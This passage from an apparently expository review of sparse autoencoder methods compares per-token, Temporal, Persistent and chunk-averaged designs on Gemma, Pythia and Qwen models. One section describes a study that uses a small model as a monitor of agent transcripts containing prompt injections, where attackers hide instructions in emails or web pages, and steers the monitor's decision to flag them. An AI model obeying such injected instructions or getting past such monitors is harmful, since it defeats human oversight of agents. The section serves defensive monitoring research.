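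A single latent may also steer weakly because the SAE has split one property among several latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that picking the latents most correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer towards it. Latents whose representations resemble the direction of a classifier trained on that behaviour steer about equally well, which suggests this kind of splitting. The latents that tend to fire near the invented latent would be natural ones to add when steering. If the difference-in-means direction turns health stories into stories about lawsuits and the latent's direction doesn't, the model can be steered towards law and the latent captures too little of what the model uses. If neither direction works, the problem is probably in the experiment.

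### Latents that stand for whatever the text is about

Some dense latents in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B seem to represent different things in different documents. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* calls them context-binding latents. Unlike in the earlier cases, the investigator can't decide in advance what steering them should produce.

These latents stay active across long stretches of text, and position doesn't explain their activity. They come in antipodal pairs, meaning two latents that point in opposite directions. Latents 7541 and 2009 in layer 12 are one pair. In a text about the sale of a casino, 7541 was active on facts about the casino and 2009 on the search for a buyer. In another text, 7541 was active on healthcare and 2009 on a press conference. When a language model was given five examples from a single document, it explained 7541 in specific terms, such as the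 band Greta Van Fleet or the effects of trauma on children. When the five examples came from different documents, its explanations were variations on "lists of related items".

The researchers used steering to test whether the model uses the two directions to represent those local concepts. They gave it web text of at least 400 tokens, ending at a line break, and collected the phrases of five or more tokens on which each latent had been active. The model then generated one continuation without steering and one steered towards each latent. To steer, the researchers removed the vector's components along both directions and added the chosen direction at the last token, at twice the activation it had reached earlier in the same text. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each continuation as more like the first latent's phrases, more like the second's, or unclear.

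The unsteered continuation may already resemble one set of phrases, so the researchers counted flips, cases where steering changed which set the continuation was judged to resemble. If steering had no real effect, about half of the flips would go in the intended direction. The share was 81.5% for one pair in layer 13 and 76.5% for another in layer 12. The researchers plotted only pairs with at least 40 flips. Getting 30 correct flips out of 40 would happen by chance about once in 900 tries, which is convincing for a single pair but less so for the best of many.

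The share of correct flips also leaves out every case in which the verdict stayed the same. If 100 prompts are each steered both ways, and the unsteered text always resembles one latent's phrases, the verdict needs to change in 100 of the 200 steered continuations. With 40 flips, 32 of them correct, the share of correct flips would be 80%, although steering produced only 32 of the 100 needed changes. Reporting both figures would show how strong the effect is and how reliable its direction is.

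For the pair 7541 and 2009, the judge called 4.3% of comparisons unclear when it compared continuations with phrases from the same text, and 71.1% when the phrases came from other documents. For the other ten pairs in the published list, the ranges were 2.4% to 5.1% with phrases from the same text and 53.1% to 79.8% with phrases from other documents.

One reading of this is that the pair works like a register, a slot that holds whichever concept is current. The model would assign one side to the casino and the other to the buyer, then reuse the same slot for something else in the next document. Another reading is that each latent has a single abstract meaning that nobody has named, perhaps something like "background" for one and "events" for the other. The casino facts would then be the background in one text and healthcare in the other.

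The contrast in the "unclear" rates rules out the possibility that the latent represents a fixed topic. A latent for law would produce legal text in any document, and a judge could recognise it from examples taken elsewhere. But the contrast isn't evidence for the register over the abstract property. Steering towards "background" in a text about a casino would produce facts about the casino, and a judge comparing them with phrases about healthcare would find no resemblance. The researchers prefer the register explanation but concede that they can't exclude the alternative.

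Other experiments could separate the two:

- Show readers several texts with 7541's passages marked, then a new text with the passages of 7541 and 2009 marked in two colours, and ask which colour belongs to 7541. If the latent is a register with arbitrary assignments, they should be right half the time. If they are right in 80 of 100 texts, the passages share something, and the readers may be able to name it.
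- Rewrite the casino text so that the search for a buyer becomes the background and the casino's features become the news. A latent for background should move to the buyer.
- Swap the order in which the two subjects appear. If the latents swap as well, the model may assign them by order of mention. That would still be a kind of register, but with a rule that someone could write down.
- Steer after a very short, neutral prompt, before there is anything to store. An empty register should have no consistent effect, whereas an abstract property might.

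If the register reading is right, a single label for each latent, the usual practice, won't work for these latents. "Trauma in children" would be a correct label for 7541 in one document and badly wrong in the next, so a monitor for childhood trauma that raised an alarm whenever 7541 fired would also flag text about casinos. A label that covers all documents would have to describe the latent's role, such as "one of the two subjects this text moves between", and the concept would have to be identified separately for each text. Methods that add up a latent's activity over a corpus, as topic models do, would also combine activity that stands for different concepts.

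This concern probably doesn't extend to the invented latent, which has no antipodal partner and fires mostly in legal documents, whereas a register would be in use whatever the subject. But the dense-latent study covers one main model and one SAE size per layer, so it is unclear how many latents in other models or SAEs behave like 7541.

### A judgement made hundreds of tokens later

A long-span latent might also affect what a model does long after the text that first activated it. Luo and colleagues tested this with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. They used Gemma-2-2B as a monitor to read records of agents built on Llama-3.3-70B. In every record with an injection, the agent had failed to carry out the attack, so the monitor couldn't detect injections just by finding a stolen file or a suspicious payment.

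They trained a classifier at the last token of the untrusted text, took the 128 latents it weighted most, and combined their decoder directions into one. At distances up to 350 tokens after the untrusted text, they asked the monitor whether to flag the record and pushed its vector by 10% of its length, first along this direction and then against it. They measured how much this changed the monitor's preference for "yes" over "no". The direction built from the slowest latents of their Persistent SAE had the largest and most consistently positive effect at every distance. Directions from ordinary SAEs had small effects or pushed the answer the wrong way.

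Luo and colleagues pushed along the direction only at the final token of the question, so the experiment shows that the monitor's answer still responds to the direction 350 tokens later. It doesn't show whether the monitor normally relies on a signal that has persisted from the injected text, though ablating the direction would help to answer that. The effect also comes from 128 of only 164 slow latents together, and any single latent might do very little. They also point out that they changed only the monitor and never tested the agent's own actions. Testing those would require an SAE for the agent's model and an intervention while the agent was choosing its next step.

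## Autoencoders trained on longer stretches of text

All the tests described so far apply to SAEs that encode each token separately, and this design causes several of the tests' difficulties. Latents that represent a whole passage are inactive on some of its tokens, and correct descriptions of these latents get low scores when scored token by token. Several groups have therefore built SAEs that use more than one token during training.

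A per-token SAE is still the right tool for finding which words activate a latent, or for changing the model's vector at a particular token, but it is poorly suited to describing a long text as a whole. With 20 active latents per token, a 500-token court opinion produces 10,000 activations, many of which concern wording or grammar.

The remedy that takes the least compute is to pool the latents of an existing SAE. When a classifier could use every latent, a running average of an ordinary SAE's latents predicted a text's subject better than the Persistent SAE did. But pooling can't produce a latent that the SAE never learned. Training a new SAE makes more sense for finding a few latents that each represent a property of a passage.

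The designs differ in what they encode, what they have to predict, and what they assume about text:

| Method | Encodes | Must predict | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token SAE | One token's vector | The same vector | Tokens are independent of each other |
| Temporal SAE | One token's vector | The same vector, using some latents that match between neighbouring tokens | A fixed share of latents changes slowly |
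| Persistent SAE | One token's vector, plus a fading record of earlier activations | The current vector | Each latent fades at its own constant rate |
| Temporal feature analysis | The current vector and all earlier ones | The current vector | Only what is new at a token needs to be sparse |
| Turn-averaged SAE | The average vector of a dialogue turn | The same average | A turn is a sensible unit |
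| Mean-Chunk SAE | The average vector of a chunk | The same average | The important properties fill much of the chunk |
| Cross-Chunk SAE | The average vector of a chunk | The average of a neighbouring chunk | What neighbouring chunks share is what matters |
| Joint-Chunk SAE | The average vector of a chunk | Both averages | Some latents should serve both purposes |

### Rewarding agreement between neighbouring tokens

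The Temporal SAE of Bhalla and colleagues changes the training loss and leaves the encoder alone. It starts from the idea that a text's subject and purpose usually stay the same from one token to the next, while grammar and word choice change. The first 20% of the latents form a high-level group, and the other 80% form a low-level group. The high-level latents have to reconstruct the vector as well as they can by themselves, and then all the latents reconstruct it together:

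$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \left\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{high}}\right\|^2 + \left\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{all}}\right\|^2$$

This leaves the low-level latents to represent whatever the high-level ones miss. A Matryoshka SAE has the same nested structure. The Temporal SAE adds a contrastive loss, which compares each token with its own predecessor and with tokens from other texts. For a batch of $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens, let $\mathbf{z}_i$ be the high-level activations at the later token of pair $i$, and $\mathbf{z}'_i$ those at the earlier token. If $s$ is cosine similarity, one half of the loss is

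$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp\, s(\mathbf{z}_i, \mathbf{z}'_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\, s(\mathbf{z}_i, \mathbf{z}'_j)}$$

The other half of the loss is the same, with the earlier and later tokens swapped. The loss is low when the high-level latents at a token resemble those at the previous token more than those elsewhere in the batch. A latent that is always on doesn't lower the loss, because it makes every pair more alike. This is the advantage over simply penalising change between neighbouring tokens, where a constant latent would incur no penalty.

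On Gemma-2-2B, the Temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance, compared with 76% for a BatchTopK SAE, and the two had equal automated interpretation scores. Bhalla and colleagues then trained classifiers on the latents' activations for MMLU exam questions. Classifiers using the Temporal SAE were better than those using ordinary SAEs at identifying a question's subject and which question a token came from, and about as good at identifying parts of speech.

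They also tested variations of the design on Pythia-160M, using classifiers that could read only five latents. Replacing the contrastive loss with a plain penalty on change lowered accuracy by 7 points for subject and 10 points for the question's identity. Pairing each token with a random one from the preceding 25 or so, instead of the one just before it, raised accuracy for the question's identity by 11 points but lowered it by 10 points for parts of speech and 2 points for subject.

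Pairing more distant tokens made the latents better at recognising a particular text but no better at recognising its subject. The contrastive loss favours anything shared by two tokens from the same text that helps to tell them apart from the rest of the batch, including subject, language, author, source and layout. A high-level latent in a Temporal SAE therefore needs the same tests for topic, genre and source as any other latent.

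Bhalla and colleagues' study of an Anthropic dataset, in which people chose the less harmful of two chatbot responses, shows the same problem in practice. The latents that were more active in the rejected responses included some for crime and violence, as expected, but also some labelled "legal and formal language" and "transition words and phrases". The latter tracked response length. Rejected responses averaged 49 tokens and chosen ones 38, because people often preferred a short, irrelevant answer to a long, harmful one. The Temporal SAE helped reveal a flaw in the data, but anyone who took its labels literally would have concluded that people dislike formal language.

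When Bhalla and colleagues spliced unrelated passages together, some of the Temporal SAE's high-level latents kept firing after their own passage had ended. The encoder processes each vector separately, as in an ordinary SAE, with no memory of earlier ones, so this carry-over must come from the model's vectors. This also lets researchers test the latents in the same way as ordinary ones, which is a practical advantage of the design.

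### Carrying each latent's signal forward

The Persistent SAE does have a memory. Luo and colleagues give each latent $j$ a state, $h_j$, which mixes its previous value with the latent's activation at the current token, $a_j$:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j\, h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)}$$

The decoder reconstructs the vector from the states instead of the activations. BatchTopK limits only the activations, to about 20 per token, so the number of states above zero can be much larger. The coefficient $\lambda_j$ sets how much of the state carries over to the next token. (The symbol is unrelated to the sparsity penalty in the earlier loss.) Training adjusts $\lambda_j$ between 0 and 0.999, along with the other parameters. It rises if carrying the latent's signal forward helps reconstruct later vectors, and falls if it doesn't.

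If the latent stops firing, its state after $n$ tokens is $\lambda_j^n$ times what it was. The half-life is the $n$ at which this factor equals one half:

$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \lambda_j}$$

A coefficient of 0.99 gives a half-life of about 69 tokens, and 0.999 gives about 693. The training sequences had only 256 tokens, and every state started each sequence at zero. A latent at the 0.999 cap would therefore never lose half of its signal within a sequence. Even if it fired with the same strength at every token, its state would reach only 23% of that strength by the end.

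The table includes three more coefficients that Luo and colleagues report and shows all five for the invented latent. In documents where the latent fires, its runs average 8 tokens and the gaps between them average about 22.

| Coefficient | Half-life in tokens | Signal left after a 22-token gap | State after 256 tokens of constant firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (median on Pythia-160M) | 0.3 | 0% | 100% |
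| 0.44 (95th percentile on Pythia-160M) | 0.8 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.918 (slowest published example on Gemma-2-2B) | 8 | 15% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 80% | 92% |
| 0.999 (the cap) | 693 | 98% | 23% |

A coefficient of 0.99 would close the invented latent's gaps almost completely, but hardly any learned coefficients come close to that. On Pythia-160M, 95% of latents lose more than half their state at every token. When Luo and colleagues made all latents share one coefficient, it settled at about 0.04, which makes the SAE nearly equivalent to an ordinary per-token SAE.

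Short training sequences don't seem to be the reason the coefficients are low. The median coefficient was 0.122 with 32-token sequences and 0.151 with 512-token sequences. Starting the coefficients at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 also made almost no difference. The size of the language model mattered more: the median rose from 0.125 on Pythia-160M to 0.338 on Pythia-12B. But even on the larger model, 95% of latents had half-lives under 1.5 tokens.

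The state alone can't explain how information lasts for hundreds of tokens. In the prompt-injection experiment, the slow latents still carried a signal 350 tokens after the untrusted text. By then, a state with a coefficient of 0.918 would have shrunk by a factor of about ten trillion, and one with a coefficient of 0.99 would have kept only 3%. Luo and colleagues suggest that the signal comes partly from the decaying state and partly from the same latents firing again. At the published decay rates, almost all of it must come from the latents firing again, because the language model retains the information and the SAE keeps detecting it.

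A slow state also brings back the problem of position, because it starts at zero and rises with distance from the start of the window even if the latent fires at a constant rate. With a coefficient of 0.99, it takes 69 tokens to reach half of its final level. Plotting the latent's activations as well as its state can reveal this effect, since a slope that appears only in the state comes from the SAE. The state also lags when the subject changes. After a switch from law to medicine, a legal latent with the same coefficient would still have half of its state 69 tokens into the medical text.

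The memory reduces reconstruction quality only slightly. On Gemma, the Persistent and BatchTopK SAEs both explained 73% of the variance, and on Pythia the Persistent SAE explained 93% and the BatchTopK SAE 94%. But on Gemma the Persistent SAE's decoder uses about 560 non-zero states per token, while the BatchTopK SAE's decoder uses about 20 activations. When Luo and colleagues limited each decoder to the 20 largest values, the Persistent SAE explained 68.9% and the BatchTopK SAE 71.7%. With 40 values the gap shrank to about one percentage point, so most of the extra states are small leftover values.

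### Separating what is new from what the context predicts

Temporal feature analysis is the method that Lubana and colleagues proposed in *Priors in Time* to avoid treating tokens as independent. It reconstructs each vector from two parts:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(t)} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i \left(z_{\text{pred},i}^{(t)} + z_{\text{new},i}^{(t)}\right)\mathbf{d}_i$$

An attention module builds the predicted part, $\mathbf{z}_{\text{pred}}$, from the earlier tokens, and this part is not constrained to be sparse. The method subtracts this part's reconstruction from the vector and applies a TopK rule to the remainder to get the new part, $\mathbf{z}_{\text{new}}$. In a long French passage, the information that the text is French should appear mostly in the predicted part, and only briefly in the new part, where the language changes.

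"Predicted" is a slightly loose term. As Luo and colleagues describe it, the module uses the current token's vector to choose which earlier tokens to draw on, then scales the result to fit that vector as closely as possible. The predicted part is therefore built from earlier vectors using information from the current one, which a true forecast would not have.

Luo and colleagues trained their own version on the same two models and 500 million tokens as their other SAEs. On Gemma, it explained 62% of the variance, 11 percentage points less than the BatchTopK SAE. The predicted and new parts together had nearly 3,700 non-zero values per token, too many to read one by one. Automated explanations of the new part scored 0.78, compared with 0.87 for the BatchTopK SAE. The attention module also added more than a billion parameters, making this version about 15 times as large as an ordinary SAE for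 Gemma.

These numbers come from a rival method's evaluation, so they call for some caution. A module with a billion parameters may need more than 500 million tokens of training, and different settings might suit it better. Reconstruction and explanation scores also don't measure what the method is designed to do. A better test would splice texts at known points and check whether the module responds to the change of subject or language and then becomes inactive.

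In a conjecture about flickering, Nostalgebraist predicted that an SAE with access to earlier tokens would need fewer active latents for the same reconstruction. Neither design has shown this so far. The Persistent SAE used about 23 activations per token on Gemma to match the BatchTopK SAE's reconstruction with 20. But it isn't a fair test of the conjecture, because its states always fade, so it can't switch on "French" once and hold it at full strength until the language changes. An attention module could do something closer to that, but Luo and colleagues' version reconstructed the vectors less well, even with thousands of extra values.

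### Averaging before encoding

The other way to deal with variation between tokens is to average it out before applying the SAE. A turn-averaged SAE reconstructs the average vector of a whole dialogue turn, so each turn gets one set of active latents, whatever its length.

Averaging favours properties of the whole turn. For example, suppose a turn has 128 tokens, and each token's vector is the sum of a fixed topic component of length 3 and a word component of length 10 that points in an unrelated direction for each token. In a single vector, the topic accounts for $3^2/(3^2+10^2)$, or about 8%, of the squared length. In the average, the topic component still has length 3, but the word components mostly cancel, leaving a length of about $10/\sqrt{128} = 0.9$, so the topic accounts for about 92% of the squared length. With a limited number of latents, a per-token SAE will use most of them for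 words, whereas training an SAE on averages favours learning the topic much more strongly.

Averaging also helps with flickering. In the earlier example of French legal text, the amounts at two tokens were 3.5 and 2.0, so only the first was above the cut-off of 2.5. Their average, 2.75, is also above it.

But averaging also weakens anything brief. A property with an amount of 10 at three of the 128 tokens contributes only 0.23 to the average, so a single threatening sentence in a long, friendly reply could easily be lost. Repeated words don't average out, so a turn that uses "plaintiff" on every line may still activate a latent for that word.

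Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, compared the two kinds of SAE on turns from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the active latents for one turn and asked it to pick that turn out of 10. It succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95% of the time with per-token latents. They also asked it which latents described a turn more completely, and it preferred the turn-averaged ones 77% of the time.

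The two results are compatible because per-token latents often identify exact words. One unusual word is enough to recognise a turn among 10 random ones, but it does little to describe the turn. The first test would be more informative with 10 turns on the same subject, which would show how much detail the averages lose. The second test depends entirely on one model's preferences. Der and colleagues present all of this as preliminary work, and they report that the descriptions were still better on turns 150 times as long as the average training turn.

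Researchers have also used turn-averaged latents to simplify attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how much each latent contributes to later latents and to the output. If 50 latents were active on each token, a 500-token turn could add 25,000 nodes to the graph, while a turn-averaged SAE with 50 active latents would add only 50. The simplified graph can show that an earlier turn's hostile tone influenced a reply, but not which sentence in that turn did so. The language model also never computes the average, so testing a link in the graph means changing the vectors at many tokens at once.

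Ordinary documents have no turns, so Wang and colleagues use chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. Their Mean-Chunk SAE encodes the average vector of a chunk $A$, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_A$, and reconstructs it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = \left\|\hat{\mathbf{y}}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_A) - \boldsymbol{\mu}_A\right\|^2$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is the SAE's output. The SAE was trained on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, with 65,536 latents and a budget of 128 active latents per chunk. A BatchTopK SAE and a Temporal SAE, trained for comparison on the same billion tokens, had the same number of latents but 128 active latents per token.

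Wang and colleagues call a latent high-level if most of its strong examples share a concept that wording and format don't explain. In the Mean-Chunk SAE, 34.8% of latents were high-level, about twice the 17.2% in the BatchTopK SAE. With 1,000 latents sampled from each, the 95% intervals are roughly 32% to 38% and 15% to 20%, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

This is the best evidence so far that averaging changes what an SAE learns. It doesn't show whether the concepts are topics, styles or functions, since all three count. The per-token and chunk-level SAEs also had very different numbers of training examples. A billion tokens provide a billion vectors for a per-token SAE but only about five million averages for a chunk-level SAE. A property that appears in a few hundred chunks may be too rare for the chunk-level SAE to learn.

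### Predicting the neighbouring passage

A chunk's average still contains traces of its particular words and layout, and the Mean-Chunk SAE has to reconstruct those too. Wang and colleagues' Cross-Chunk SAE avoids this by predicting the average of the neighbouring chunk, $B$, from the average of $A$, and the reverse:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\hat{\mathbf{y}}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_A) - \boldsymbol{\mu}_B\right\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\hat{\mathbf{y}}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_B) - \boldsymbol{\mu}_A\right\|^2$$

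A word that occurs in $A$ but not in $B$ doesn't help with the prediction, so training doesn't push the SAE to keep it. Running the two chunks through the language model separately prevents the SAE from predicting the first chunk using information that attention has copied into the second.

The Joint-Chunk SAE does both tasks with one set of activations. All of its latents reconstruct the chunk itself, and the first half of them also predict the neighbour:

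$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}\left[\frac{\left\|\hat{\mathbf{y}}_{\text{self}}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_A) - \boldsymbol{\mu}_A\right\|^2}{b_{\text{self}}} + \alpha\,\frac{\left\|\hat{\mathbf{y}}_{\text{partner}}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_A) - \boldsymbol{\mu}_B\right\|^2}{b_{\text{partner}}}\right]$$

Each $b$ is the error from always guessing the average target, which puts the two tasks on the same scale. In the main experiments $\alpha$ is 0.25, so the chunk's own reconstruction has a weight of 80% and the prediction 20%. Raising $\alpha$ to 1.5 lowered the variance explained in the chunk from 92.6% to 89.7% and did not improve the prediction of the neighbour. With three larger values of $\alpha$, between 29.5% and 34.4% of latents were high-level, so this result doesn't depend on setting $\alpha$ to 0.25.

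Wang and colleagues tested how well the latents connect passages that share few words. For each query passage, they searched 749 candidates of equal length for another passage from the same document, and counted a success if that passage ranked among the five with the most similar latents. The two passages shared at most 10% of their combined vocabulary. The Cross-Chunk SAE succeeded 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE, the best of the per-token autoencoders. Random guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time.

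The Cross-Chunk SAE has an advantage here because recognising passages from the same document is close to what its training required. The 10% limit also applies only to shared words, so two passages from one computer program may meet it and still share a programming language and indentation style. The other candidates come from all over the Pile, so matching the source of the text could account for much of the success.

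Wang and colleagues' tests on scientific papers are better evidence about subject, because the papers all come from the same archive and belong to roughly the same genre. For each paper, they found 10 of the other papers with the most similar latents and measured how many were from the same field. The share was 70.6% for the Cross-Chunk SAE, 67.8% for the Temporal SAE, 66.7% for BatchTopK and 66.6% for Mean-Chunk. The Cross-Chunk SAE is still the best, but by about 3 points instead of 13. The two tests measure different things, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable, but part of the advantage in retrieval seems to come from something other than subject.

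A harder version of the retrieval test would take all the wrong candidates from the same source as the right one. With court opinions, for example, the SAE would have to distinguish the other half of a case from 748 passages in the same court's other cases.

### Smoothness that training puts there

The training loss of an ordinary SAE does not favour latents that stay active for a whole document, so finding one is informative. The losses of Temporal and Cross-Chunk SAEs come close to requiring such latents, so persistence is much weaker evidence that a latent in these SAEs means something. For instance, the Cross-Chunk SAE has the highest persistence lift of the five SAEs that Wang and colleagues compared, as expected from its training loss.

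The states of a Persistent SAE are smooth for an even simpler reason. Rearranging the update rule gives

$$h_j^{(t)} - h_j^{(t-1)} = (1-\lambda_j)\left(a_j^{(t)} - h_j^{(t-1)}\right)$$

so a latent with a coefficient of 0.9 can move only a tenth of the way to its new activation at each token, whatever it represents. On Luo and colleagues' measure of jumps between neighbouring tokens, the states of the slowest 1% of latents on Gemma score only 0.03, compared with 0.14 for the BatchTopK SAE. The activations that feed those states score 0.26, so the smoothness comes from the averaging.

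One result suggests that smoothing alone doesn't explain these findings. Luo and colleagues kept the encoder of a trained BatchTopK SAE fixed and then learned a coefficient for each latent. This preserved the reconstruction, but the slowest 1% of latents predicted a text's subject with an AUC of only 0.55 or 0.56, compared with 0.80 in the Persistent SAE, where the encoder and coefficients were trained together. Joint training therefore seems to change which properties the slow latents represent. However, the later fitting used fewer than a million tokens, compared with about 500 million for the full SAE, and a longer run might have closed some of the gap.

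Drawing every batch from a single source and genre, such as opinions from one court, could test whether a contrastive loss finds subject matter. Language, layout and register would no longer distinguish the pairs, so the latents would have to encode some other difference. Repeating the training on a language model with random weights would show how much smoothness the method produces when the model has learned nothing. None of the five papers includes either control in its main results.

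### Conflicting results for Temporal SAEs

Each of these methods looks best in the paper that introduced it. The Temporal SAE is the only one that other groups have retrained more than once, and their results don't all agree with the original. The table gives the average jump between neighbouring tokens, where lower values mean smoother latents:

| Temporal SAE | Pythia-160M, high-level | Pythia-160M, low-level | Gemma-2-2B, high-level | Gemma-2-2B, low-level |
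|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained by Bhalla and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| As retrained by Luo and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The two groups of latents have the same results to two decimal places on Gemma, but on Pythia the latents that training should have made smooth are more erratic than the others. Luo and colleagues also found no clear difference between the groups in how long their signal lasts, as measured by $R_j(\tau)$.

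Wang and colleagues also got mixed results. Their Temporal SAE was the best per-token SAE at retrieval, but only 16.8% of its latents were high-level, about the same as for BatchTopK. The Temporal SAE also responded more to typical reasoning words than to the reasoning itself.

Some of this may come from differences in training. Bhalla and colleagues' loss gives equal weight to the two reconstructions, whereas Luo and colleagues give the high-level one a weight of 0.2 and the full one 0.8. Wang and colleagues also use 0.2 and 0.8, but they divide each similarity by 0.1 before taking the exponential, a step that isn't in Bhalla and colleagues' published formula. This division changes the strength of the contrastive loss a great deal. For a batch of 1,000 pairs in which each token is identical to its own predecessor and has nothing in common with the others, the loss is 0.04 with the division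 but 5.9 without it, hardly better than the 6.9 for latents that don't distinguish the pairs.

The 16.8% figure may also mask a real difference between the high-level and low-level latents. Wang and colleagues sampled from the whole SAE, and 80% of its latents are in the low-level group, which isn't trained to be smooth. For example, if 34.4% of the high-level latents and 12.4% of the low-level ones had passed the test (invented figures), the total would still be 16.8%. Separate results for the two groups would show whether they differ. Bhalla and colleagues' classifiers, by contrast, could use the latents that best predicted each label, so a few good ones were enough.

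The steering results are hard to compare for similar reasons. Bhalla and colleagues steered with 30 latents and found that the high-level latents of their Temporal SAE changed the subject of the output with less loss of coherence than ordinary latents, and worked over a wider range of strengths. Wang and colleagues found that Mean-Chunk latents steered best among their five SAEs, but they kept the highest score for each latent over at least five strengths. An output with no change scores 50, so picking the best of five noisy judgements would push the average above 50 even if steering did nothing. The comparison between SAEs may still hold, but the scores are too high.

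### Choosing a method

No independent group has compared all of these designs on the same model with the same tests. Until someone does, the choice depends mainly on how precisely the investigator needs to locate a property in the text. A chunk-level latent has one value for up to 512 tokens, so it can't show which paragraph of a judgment turned it on, or whether a quotation in the middle turned it off. An investigator can also use a chunk-level SAE to find the relevant documents and then a per-token SAE to examine the passages inside them.

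| Purpose | Method to try first | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Find the words that activate a latent, or edit the model at one token | Per-token SAE | Gaps in activity that don't reflect the text |
| Classify documents by a known property | Per-token SAE with pooled latents | Document length and source |
| Follow a subject through a text, token by token | Temporal SAE | Whether the high-level latents really are smoother on this model |
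| Find a small set of latents that carry context | Persistent SAE | Lag after a change of subject, and the rise at the start of the window |
| Find where a text departs from what came before | Temporal feature analysis | Whether the new part responds at known splices |
| Summarise or audit long conversations | Turn-averaged SAE | Brief events that the average hides |
| Find concepts that don't depend on particular words | Mean-Chunk SAE | Rare properties, and words that recur throughout a chunk |
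| Retrieve related passages | Cross-Chunk SAE | Matches by source or layout instead of subject |
| Describe passages and retrieve related ones with the same latents | Joint-Chunk SAE | How results change with the weight on the neighbouring chunk |
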